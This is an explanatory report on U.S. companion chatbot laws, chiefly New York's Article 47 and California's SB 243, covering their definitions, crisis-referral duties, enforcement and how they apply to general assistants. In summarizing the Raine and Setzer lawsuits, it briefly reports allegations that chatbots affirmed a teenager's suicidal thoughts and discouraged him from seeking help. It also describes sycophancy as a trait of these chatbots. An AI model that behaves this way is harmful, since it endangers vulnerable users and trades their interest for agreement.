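# Companion Chatbot Laws and the Regulation of General-Purpose AI Behavior

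## Companion chatbots, general-purpose models and the two kinds of AI law

A companion chatbot is an AI system that talks in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi are built for this and offer the user a persona to befriend or confide in. General assistants such as ChatGPT can fill the same role because they converse fluently and can recall earlier conversations. Since 2025, several American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, beginning with New York and California. The details vary by state, but operators must make clear that the chatbot is a machine and direct users who mention suicide to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The legal definitions are often broad enough to cover general assistants, which run on some of the most capable AI models. Legislators have also been trying to regulate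 those models for a different reason, the risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the companion laws will lead to that second kind of rule, replace it, or have little effect on it.

### Model, product and operator

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on general-purpose models, which are AI models built for many tasks. Such a model reads the conversation so far and generates a reply one fragment of text at a time. A student may ask for help with an essay, look up a historical date, and then mention that she has stopped sleeping, and the same model produces all three replies.

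Many people use general-purpose assistants for emotional support or companionship. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% of whom reported using AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. In another British survey, which the charity Mental Health UK commissioned in late 2025, 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and two thirds of them had used a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated mental health app. OpenAI has estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of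 *SB 1119* (2026), puts the 0.07% at roughly 560,000 people. That implies about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week. Even if OpenAI's estimates are several times too high, they represent a large number of people.

Distinguishing the model, the product and the operator helps show whom a law binds. The model is the trained network. New York's *Section 1700* (2025), published by the New York State Senate, describes it as "a component of an information system". The product is the model plus everything a company adds to it, including standing instructions, memory of past chats, filters, age settings and the phone app. The operator is whoever makes the product available to users. OpenAI trains its models and also offers ChatGPT, so it is both developer and operator. A small firm that rents a model from a larger one and gives it a name and a personality operates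 a companion chatbot without having trained a model. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims pointed out that California's law applies to any such firm, not just to developers.

Companion laws place their duties on the operator, and an operator can only change the parts of the system it controls. A company that trains its own model can train it further to change how it responds to despair. A company that uses another company's model can write instructions, check messages with a separate detector and display a hotline number. Either approach could satisfy a law that requires a crisis referral, so a law can govern what users of a general-purpose model see without changing the model itself.

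How far the laws reach beyond dedicated companion apps depends on their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers any system with a conversational interface that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", but exempts bots that serve only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The word "only" narrows the exemption. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned before the bill passed that it could cover a chatbot meant mainly for business if people could also use it for companionship. The Assembly committee later wrote that ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots. It cited their first-person speech, emotional language, recall of earlier chats and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

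New York's law defines an AI companion by its design, as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, and excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant therefore has a better argument for exemption in New York than in California. Researchers who study the harms tend to favor the wider definition. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, for example, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended.

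### Conduct rules and process rules

Companion chatbot laws contain two kinds of rules. Conduct rules govern what a model may say or do. For example, California's SB 243 requires a notice referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. Process rules govern what a company must assess, document, publish or report. For example, from July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referrals they issued.

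An inspector could check a rule about a chatbot's behavior by typing messages and reading the replies, and a rule about documentation by asking for the paperwork. The two kinds of rule overlap in SB 243, which forbids an operator to run the chatbot unless the operator "maintains a protocol" for preventing suicidal content. Referring users to crisis services is one required part of that protocol. An operator with no protocol plainly breaks the law, but the text is much less clear about whether an operator with a good protocol breaks it when the software misses one message.

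### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot that played a television character. His family filed a wrongful death suit in federal court in Orlando that October. The suit alleged, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *SB 243* (2025), that he had become increasingly isolated and had spoken openly to the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, cited Setzer's death as a reason for the bill when the committee considered it in April 2025. Character.AI later announced a ban on users under 18. In January 2026, after a judge had declined to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits from several families over teenagers' suicides.

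Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT's replies affirmed his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. In early September OpenAI announced that it would let parents link their account to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and be notified when the system detects acute distress. No companion chatbot law was yet in force in New York or California.

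The second case, Raine's, mattered because it involved ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as an assistant for almost anything. Setzer had used an app built around invented characters, and a legislature could have responded to his death with a law confined to such apps. That law would not have covered ChatGPT. The definition in California's SB 243 already covered general assistants before Raine died. The bill's March 2025 text applied to systems that could meet a user's social needs and exempted only customer-service bots. Later amendments narrowed the bill by exempting productivity tools, video game characters and some voice-activated speakers. The Raine case gave legislators a reason to keep general assistants inside the definition.

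Officials have since also turned their attention to general-purpose models. Six of the eight cases of alleged chatbot-linked harm that the Assembly committee listed in July 2026 involve ChatGPT, although ChatGPT has so many users that this count is weak evidence of which product is more dangerous. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states sent a single letter to companion-app companies and general-purpose developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Among other things, they asked for safety tests before release on the models themselves, not just on the operator's filters.

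### Were these laws the first?

*Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes SB 243 and New York's law as among the first few enacted on companion chatbots, and SB 243 as the first with protections tailored to minors. Both descriptions seem right. The two laws were not, strictly speaking, the first to govern how general-purpose models behave, though some of the earlier laws are much stronger counterexamples than others.

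Even within the United States, the companion laws were not the first to require bots to disclose that they are machines. California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) made it unlawful to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. In *I Am Robot*, the law firm Perkins Coie called it the first regulation of its kind in the country. But it is a weak precedent, because it applies to automated online accounts and requires an intent to deceive. An assistant that its maker openly labels as AI falls outside it.

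Utah came much closer. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) defined generative AI as a system that learns from data, interacts with people and produces unscripted, humanlike output, which describes every general assistant. A business using such a system in dealings covered by the state's consumer laws had to disclose this to anyone who asked. A company that broke one of those laws also could not defend itself by blaming the AI for the offending statement. So by May 2024, when the act took effect, American law held companies responsible for some of a general-purpose model's output. But the clause barring that defense only applies existing consumer law to AI output and adds no rule about what that output should be.

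In 2025 Utah limited its general disclosure duty to direct questions and "high-risk" interactions, such as those involving sensitive data and significant medical or financial decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. The Utah Legislature also passed a chapter on mental health chatbots, *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025). It covers any generative system that holds therapy-like conversations and that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. A general assistant might well qualify. The chapter took effect on 7 May 2025, six months before New York's law.

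Governments outside the United States had already regulated the content of replies. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have applied since August 2023 to any service that generates text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They ban broad classes of output, forbid endangering the physical and psychological well-being of others, and require providers to keep minors from becoming dependent on the service. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model. No clause in SB 243 requires such training.

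The EU's AI Act supplies another. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives chatbots that promote self-harm to users as an example, drawing on non-binding European Commission guidelines. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, before either American companion law took effect, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) notes that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026, eighteen months later. The EU's general duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system took effect the same day, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), so Europe required disclosure later than New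 York and California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the act the first law in the world to draw firm prohibitions on AI behaviors or uses. That is hard to reconcile with the Chinese measures, and claims to be first in this field usually depend on an unstated qualification.

The companion laws impose a duty toward users in crisis, which none of the earlier laws contains. Utah's mental health chapter restricts advertising and the sale of user data and expressly allows a chatbot to recommend a therapist, but it does not require a response to someone who mentions suicide. The bill that created the chapter also gives suppliers with detailed compliance policies a legal defense, according to the State of Utah's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), but this is an incentive that suppliers may ignore. China's 2023 measures mention psychological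 well-being but give no instruction about users in distress. A chatbot that ignores a cry for help has probably not manipulated anyone in the sense of Article 5.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025), which took effect on 5 November 2025, makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal expressions and referring the user to a crisis service. China followed with draft rules on companion AI that called for set responses to suicide risk, a handover to a human operator and contact with guardians (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*). The World Internet Conference (2026) reported in April that the final measures ban content that encourages suicide or self-harm. They took effect on 15 July 2026. Just Security observed that China also forbids inducing emotional dependency in users of any age,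 while the American state laws concentrate on acute harms such as suicide and sexual exploitation.

The claim therefore holds for the United States, and may hold for the world, if it means that these were the first laws to prescribe how a conversational AI product must respond to a person at risk. It must refer to the product rather than the model because a New York or California operator can meet the duty without changing the model.

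### Frontier rules

The other kind of law regulates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which statutes usually identify by the amount of computing power used to train them. Frontier rules, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, address catastrophic risks from these models, such as help with building a weapon that could kill many people. They bind the developer, even when another company offers the product, and consist mostly of process rules on safety plans and incident reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and SB 243 two weeks later. A company such as OpenAI can fall under both kinds of law, as the developer of a model and as the operator of a chatbot that runs on it. Because of this overlap, one kind of law could conceivably shape the other, but something would have to carry over between them: a legal tool such as an independent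 audit, a regulator whose staff have learned how models work, or a court ruling on how far a state may dictate a model's output.

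## The first two laws: New York's Article 47 and California's SB 243

Both laws center on a crisis referral, but they differ in which products they cover, what else operators must do for users, and who can sue over a violation. Because their coverage differs, ChatGPT may be a companion chatbot under California's law but not under New York's.

### New York's Article 47

New York's legislature passed its law as part of the 2025 state budget. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* became law on 9 May 2025 and added Article 47 to the General Business Law. The article took effect 180 days later, on 5 November.

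Under Section 1700, an AI companion simulates a sustained human relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal matters. The section joins these features with "and", so a system that never asks an unprompted emotional question seems to fall outside the definition, even if it remembers earlier sessions. The relationship may be platonic, so a chatbot can qualify by playing a friend as well as a lover. The section excludes products for efficiency, research or technical help, as well as systems that a business uses solely for customer service or for internal purposes.

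Section 1701 requires a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts" to detect and address a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At a minimum, the protocol must detect these expressions and show the user a notice that refers them to the 988 hotline, a crisis text line or another suitable service. Self-harm includes deliberate injury without intent to die.

"Reasonable efforts" is a standard of care, so an operator whose detector misses an oblique message has not necessarily broken the law. But the article sets no error rate, testing requirement or clinical standard for judging whether the efforts were reasonable, and it does not explain what "addressing" suicidal thoughts involves beyond the referral. The section also deals only with what the user writes and has no rule about what the chatbot may write about suicide.

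Under section 1702, the operator must tell users clearly, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction, although once a day is enough, and repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Adults and children get the same notice, even if they already know they are talking to a chatbot.

Under Section 1703, the state attorney general enforces the law and may ask a court to stop or prevent violations and to impose civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A full year of violation would cost at most about $5.5 million. That could put a small companion app out of business, but the largest developers would probably worry more about an injunction. Penalties go to a suicide prevention fund that the same bill created.

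Article 47 contains neither a private right of action, meaning a right for injured people to sue, nor a 24-hour suspension, though some summaries describe both. The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) lists five sections, and the fifth only preserves the rest of the article if a court strikes down a part. In *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, an explainer from the law firm Fenwick, Mitrani writes more cautiously that the law does not explicitly provide a private right of action. Courts occasionally infer such a right from a statute that doesn't mention one, but a family suing under Article 47 would first have to persuade a court to do so.

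### SB 243, section by section

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as The Decoder's *California passes first U.S. law regulating AI companion chatbots* (2025) reported. At about the same time, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other high-risk behavior. Newsom warned that this could unintentionally become a total ban. SB 243 lets minors keep using companion chatbots, subject to conditions.

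The final text from the California Legislature occupies sections 22601 to 22606 of the Business and Professions Code. Under section 22601, a companion chatbot must give adaptive, humanlike responses as well as be capable of meeting social needs. The section makes three exclusions:

- bots "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance;
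- video game characters whose replies stay within the game and that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce output likely to stir the user's emotions.

Section 22602 contains the main duties. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. This requirement is much narrower than New York's notice requirement, because few people who open an app labeled as AI could claim they mistook it for a human.

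The same section makes the crisis protocol a condition of operating, so an operator without one breaks the law even if no user mentions suicide. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

In July 2025, California's bill still called for a protocol for addressing suicidal thoughts "expressed by a user", which is close to New York's wording. The enacted version requires a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" from reaching the user, so it also covers what the chatbot writes. It omits New York's "reasonable efforts" qualifier, and a plaintiff could use that omission to argue for a stricter standard, although the duty is still only to maintain a protocol.

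Section 22602 gives three further protections to users the operator knows are minors. The operator must tell them that they are interacting with AI. During a continuing interaction, it must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

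From 1 July 2027, section 22603 requires operators to report annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of referrals in the preceding calendar year, so the first should cover 2026. It must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and for prohibiting chatbot responses about them. The report may not include personal information, and the office must post data from it online.

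The office belongs to the California Department of Public Health (2025), which said in a bulletin that it would review the data from the reports to make further policy recommendations. The department told legislators that it could do the work with its existing staff, according to the fiscal comments in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly floor vote. SB 243 does not give the office the power to reject a weak protocol or fine anyone.

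SB 243 relies on injured people to enforce it and names no public enforcer, the reverse of New York's arrangement. Under section 22605, anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation may sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Section 22604 requires a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Section 22606 leaves every other legal duty in place, so complying with SB 243 does not protect an operator from, for example, a wrongful death suit.

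### Which systems the definitions cover

The California definition depends on the phrase "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which makes the test about what a system can do. The law firm ZwillGen highlights this focus on capabilities in *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025). It would not help an operator to show that it never meant people to befriend its product, or that few of them do. Legislative staff cited a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which only a small subset used it as a companion, but under this test a small subset is enough to show that the chatbot can meet social needs.

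The statute does not define "social needs". In a joint letter objecting to this, TechNet, a technology trade group, and other business associations asked whether a model that runs a mock job interview meets a social need, and whether a model that can draw on earlier queries is "able to sustain a relationship". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 8 July 2025, responds that the term comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which social needs are the drive to belong that people usually satisfy through friends, partners and family. On that reading, a mock interview would not normally count. On memory, staff replied that recalling earlier conversations is what lets a chatbot build rapport.

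The reference to Maslow helps with the easy cases, but it provides no test for when software can fill the place of a friend, and Maslow was describing people. Still, it is hard to think of a fluent assistant with a memory that would not qualify. Staff pointed to a *New York Times* profile of a woman who had told ChatGPT to play an inattentive partner and had then fallen in love with it. Her case shows that the system is capable of producing this experience, though not that the experience is common.

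A smaller ambiguity is whether the features listed next in the definition are examples or requirements. The chatbot meets social needs "including by" showing humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum lists both features as elements of the definition. The question hardly matters for ChatGPT, which has both, but it could decide whether the definition covers a chatbot that forgets every conversation when the user closes the window.

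The first exclusion is of little help to a general assistant. Much of what people do with ChatGPT is productivity, research or technical assistance, but the exclusion covers only systems "used only for" such purposes, so one other use defeats it. The statute also does not specify whose use counts. A tool that only answers questions about a law firm's own contracts would qualify on any reading, but an assistant that drafts contracts and also consoles someone after a breakup would not, whatever its operator intended.

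The other two exclusions suggest that legislators understood how far the definition reached, since a law that covered only artificial companions would not need to exempt smart speakers. The speaker exemption is also conditional. It covers a speaker that sets timers and plays music, but probably not one that runs a general-purpose model and remembers earlier conversations.

TechNet and the committee's staff both read the bill as covering general-purpose systems, though they disagreed about whether it should. TechNet complained that the definition still included "general purpose AI models", which it considered much less likely to confuse anyone. Staff replied that the bill's concern was emotional dependence and that including such models was "essential". TechNet's reading alone would be weak evidence, since opponents have a reason to exaggerate a bill's breadth, but the staff defended that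 breadth rather than saying TechNet had misread the bill. The September floor analysis reprinted TechNet's complaint about the definition, so that month's amendments had not resolved it.

SB 243 is better read as covering the general assistants that companies offer to the public. A lawyer for an assistant's maker could quote a passage in the same staff analyses that contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with platforms that companies explicitly market as companions. But that passage describes the market, and the later analysis of the bill's scope is unambiguous. A court need not follow committee staff, but it would have to read "capable" as something like "intended" to leave ChatGPT out.

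New York's definition makes for a closer case because it depends on design and requires unprompted emotional questions, which California's definition never mentions. CTV News' *Google adds Gemini crisis features amid lawsuit over user's suicide* reports that Google said it trained its assistant Gemini to avoid acting as a humanlike companion and to resist simulating emotional intimacy. That is good evidence that Gemini is outside New York's law, but it matters in California only if the training worked so well that Gemini can no longer meet anyone's social needs.

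New York's exclusion for products designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help is less certain to cover a general assistant. A company that advertises its assistant for essays, travel plans and advice about family conflicts may have trouble identifying the product's primary purpose. Even so, an industry group commenting on another California bill in 2026 recommended that the state adopt New York's definition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988*.

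The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), prepared for the state's legislature, comes close to California's position. It found no meaningful distinction between AI companions and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying language models and from design features such as sycophancy. This finding supports adopting a broad definition, but it does not settle how a court should read New York's narrower one.

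### What the legislature cut from SB 243

The bill that became SB 243 was considerably stronger in the summer of 2025 than the law Newsom signed. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) noted that the bill required third-party audits without requiring the auditor to be independent. The bill also sent annual reports to the Department of Health Care Services without saying what the department should do with them. By July, it required independent auditors and sent the reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention instead. Amendments on 4 September removed much of this.

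| | Bill of 3 July 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use | No rule |
| Notice that the chatbot is artificial | All users, at the start and every three hours | Users whom the chatbot would otherwise mislead; known minors, with a reminder every three hours |
| Audits | Regular independent audits, with a public summary | None |
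| Annual count | How often the operator detected suicidal thoughts in users, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator issued a crisis referral |
| Exclusions | Customer service bots | Also other business and productivity bots, some video game characters and some voice assistants |

The rule on engagement was meant to address habit-forming design, such as a chatbot that sends "I miss you" to someone who has stopped writing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued in the spring that a blanket restriction of this kind would violate the First Amendment because it would stop even adults from using such chatbots as they liked. The group had also called the protocol requirement vague because the phrase "including, but not limited to", which is still in the law, leaves operators to guess what else a sufficient protocol needs.

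Audits would have mattered most to the later question of whether companion laws can serve as a model for frontier rules. TechNet objected that audits and reports would add significant costs for general-purpose models without making users much safer. Committee staff answered that the large developers already ran systems to detect suicidal thoughts and presumably knew how often these were triggered, and that outside audits kept companies from "grading their own homework". The September amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum saw this as a sign that state legislators still preferred disclosure and protocols to more prescriptive oversight.

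The change to the annual count received less attention. The July version would have required operators to report how many times they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how many times their chatbots "brought up suicidal ideation or actions with the user". The second figure would have given the state some information about the chatbot's own conduct. It would have been awkward to collect, because someone would have had to decide whether a chatbot that asks a despairing user about suicidal thoughts has "brought up" the subject in the harmful sense. The enacted law requires only the number of referrals, which is easy to count but a doubtful measure of safety.

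Section 22603 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", even though the final law no longer requires them to report such measurements. The provision would have made sense alongside the July version's count of detections. In the enacted law, it presumably applies to the detector that triggers the referral. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the statute defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation".

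The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support for the bill over the September amendments. In a letter quoted in the floor analysis, it called the amended bill "little more than value signaling" and objected to the loss of audits, the weaker notices, the new exemptions and the wait until July 2027 for the first reports. It also objected that the protections for minors would apply only where an operator had actual knowledge of a user's age, which operators can easily avoid acquiring.

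That seems too harsh, because the industry did not win everything. The September analysis reprints TechNet's objections to the definition and to private lawsuits but omits its earlier objections to notices, reports and audits. Despite the two remaining objections, the law kept a definition broad enough to cover ChatGPT and a right for injured users to sue. It lost most of the provisions that would have let outsiders check how a chatbot behaves.

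### The protocols that operators have published

Since January 2026, the publication duty has applied to every operator that SB 243 covers. The law does not require a particular format or a citation to the statute, so a help page could be enough. The companies' postings vary a good deal.

The clearest response to the law came from Inflection AI, which makes the chatbot Pi. The company describes its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, dated 22 December 2025, as a protocol under section 22601 of the California code. When Pi detects suicidal content, it acknowledges the user's distress and directs the user to local services through ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of helplines. Pi also interrupts conversations that could encourage self-harm and may temporarily pause the chat. Inflection tests its models against its own safety benchmarks and gives them examples of good crisis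 responses.

Anthropic's published protocol for its assistant Claude closely follows SB 243, though it names no statute. In it, Anthropic describes "evidence-based methods", commits to preventing harmful content, and warns that the service may not suit some people, including minors. The company trains Claude to respond to distress with care and to encourage contact with other people. In its consumer app, a separate automated system looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with crisis services, also through ThroughLine. The banner can appear when a user is worried about someone else or is writing fiction with suicide as a major theme. If each banner counts as a referral, the annual referral count will include people who were never at risk.

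OpenAI and Google describe similar measures in help pages and blog posts. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that a small message such as "Help is available," with local helplines from ThroughLine, may appear when the company's systems detect possible distress. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company has also trained ChatGPT itself to refer American users who express suicidal intent to 988. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes a redesigned crisis module for Gemini with one-touch access to a hotline. These pages do not mention SB 243, but they might satisfy its publication duty because they describe how each company responds to users in crisis.

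Meta and Character.AI have announced chatbot restrictions for minors, but any full protocols they have posted are not prominent. In September 2025, before SB 243 became law, Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm and suicide with teenagers, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI And Meta Say They're Fixing AI Chatbots to Better Respond* (2025). Character.AI said it would largely ban minors from its chatbots, as Harrison Dupré reported for Futurism. Neither announcement would be enough on its own to comply with SB 243, because the duty to maintain and publish a protocol also covers adult users.

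Some smaller companion apps have been more explicit. A help page from JanitorAI (2026) links to a suicide and self-harm protocol under the label "CA SB 243". CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services* sets out a protocol "to prevent the production of self-harm content", a phrase very close to the statute's. CHAI scans every user message and, when it finds self-harm content, withholds the reply or substitutes a safer one.

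The difference may arise partly because the maker of a companionship app risks nothing by citing the law, while the maker of a general assistant would come close to conceding that its product is a companion chatbot. This explanation of the companies' motives is speculative. Anthropic's document suggests that a company can prepare for SB 243 without making that concession.

The protocols also differ on what a chatbot should do once it has recognized a crisis. Claude is supposed to stay in the conversation and remain supportive. Pi may pause the conversation, CHAI may refuse to reply, and Meta has ruled out the subject with teenagers. SB 243 appears to allow all of these, although section 22603, read literally, could rule out even a supportive reply. It requires operators to report their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation", and a kind reply that urges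 someone to call a friend is such a response. Anthropic's wording avoids the problem by targeting content that "promotes or facilitates" suicide or self-harm, which is surely closer to what the legislators meant.

The published protocols also don't show that the law changed anyone's practice. In July 2025, three months before Newsom signed the bill, the committee staff wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detected suicidal thoughts and directed users to crisis resources.

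### A 16-year-old under both laws

Suppose a 16-year-old uses a general assistant for his school essays. Eventually he also starts talking to it at night about his day, for about 40 minutes at a time. The assistant retains what he told it in earlier conversations. After three months of these conversations, he writes one night that he wants to die.

If he lives in New York, Article 47 applies only if the assistant is an AI companion. The assistant retains information about him and has kept up a dialogue about personal matters. It may also ask emotional questions that go beyond his prompts, as many assistants do when they end a reply by asking how the user feels. The harder question is whether the company designed it to simulate a relationship. His 90 nights of conversation count for little here, because they do not change what the designers intended. If the company persuades a court that it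 designed and marketed the assistant primarily for efficiency or research, Article 47 gives him neither the notices nor the referral.

If the article applies, he has seen a notice that he was not talking to a human on each of those 90 nights. When he writes that he wants to die, the protocol should detect the message and show him the 988 hotline or something similar. His age makes no difference. If the detector misses the message, the attorney general can investigate whether the company's efforts were reasonable and seek penalties. His parents cannot sue under Article 47 unless a court finds that it implies a private right to sue, although they could still bring an ordinary wrongful death or negligence claim if he came to harm.

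If he lives in California, the assistant almost certainly counts as a companion chatbot, and did even when he used it only for essays. The protocol duty therefore applies from his first login. The general disclosure duty probably doesn't apply, because he knows he is using an AI product and nothing has misled him.

His protection as a minor depends on what the operator knows. If he gave his real birthdate, the operator knows his age. If he claimed to be 19, it may still learn his age from his phone, because another California law requires app stores to pass age signals to developers. ZwillGen expects these signals to become one of the main ways of determining when the duties apply. The operator may also estimate his age itself. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account may move into the teenage version when the company's system predicts that its owner may be under 18.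 SB 243 does not specify whether a prediction amounts to knowledge. A company that had already moved him to the teenage version would have trouble denying that it knew he was a minor, while a company that never checked could truthfully say it did not know. The statute thus gives the less careful company the better defense, as the Tech Oversight Project complained.

Even if the operator knows his age, he never sees the break reminder, because it is due after three hours of continuing interaction and he leaves after 40 minutes. Both statutes base the reminder on the length of a session, but his problem is that he returns every night, which adds up to about 60 hours over three months. OpenAI's own reminder for teenagers is stricter than the law and comes after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety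 Protections* (2026), but he would not trigger that either. The same product lets families set "Quiet Hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable, which would have interrupted his nightly use.

When he writes that he wants to die, California's law requires the operator to refer him to a crisis service, and the operator's protocol should keep the assistant from producing content that makes things worse. Neither state requires the assistant to end the conversation. California's enacted text omits the "immediate interruption of the interaction" that the July 2025 committee analysis described as a required part of the protocol. Neither law requires anyone to tell his parents or to have a person read the exchange. OpenAI has gone further than both laws by alerting linked parents to signs of distress. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* adds that the company may involve law enforcement in a rare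 emergency if it cannot reach a parent.

Suppose the referral never appears and he is hurt. His family can sue in California under section 22605. They would have to show that the operator violated the law and that the violation caused the injury. Proving a violation is difficult if the operator had a reasonable protocol that missed one message. The $1,000 minimum matters less when actual damages are large than when repeated lapses cause little measurable loss. Thirty violations would be worth at least $30,000 if a court counted each one separately and accepted that they had injured him. TechNet had this kind of exposure in mind when it warned about liability for a glitch that delays a three-hour notice.

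His conversation that night may eventually be counted in the public record. If the operator showed him a hotline number in 2026, it must include that referral in the total it reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention in 2027, but the total will leave him out if the detector missed him. The July version of the bill would also have required the operator to count cases in which the assistant brought up suicide first, a requirement that is not in the law Newsom signed.

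## The laws of 2026: from crisis protocols to risk assessments and audits

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws. Most of these laws follow the pattern New York and California set in 2025. In autumn 2026, the governors of both states signed second laws that protect only children but go much further. California's requires risk assessments and outside audits, while New York's bans a dozen kinds of chatbot behavior.

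### The twelve states

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), by three lawyers at DLA Piper, compares the laws that were in force or awaiting their start date on 1 September. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Most of the states bar operators from offering a chatbot without this protocol, as California did. Ten also require protections for minors, such as blocking sexually explicit content, avoiding rewards that prolong use, and providing parental controls.

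| State | In effect | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Same duties toward adults and minors |
| California | January 2026 | Annual referral counts from July 2027 |
| Hawaii | By September 2026 | No exception for business chatbots |
| Colorado | 2027 | Broad definition; age estimation; escalation in repeated or severe crises; limits on posing as a health professional, dietitian or attorney |
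| Connecticut | 2027 | Broad definition; ban on offering minors a chatbot capable of listed harms |
| Georgia | 2027 | Age estimation where the risk of access to sexually explicit features justifies it; escalation |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Broad definition |
| Oregon | 2027 | Escalation based on clinical practice |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | No added duties toward minors |
| Washington | 2027 | Chatbots may not claim to be human to any user |

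The five broad definitions matter most for general assistants. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. Most of the other states also require humanlike features and a relationship that lasts over several interactions. A lawyer in California can argue about whether ChatGPT is capable of meeting someone's social needs, but there is little to argue about in these five states because ChatGPT plainly simulates conversation. The laws exempt business chatbots and some narrow functions, but those exemptions are unlikely to help an assistant that will discuss anything.

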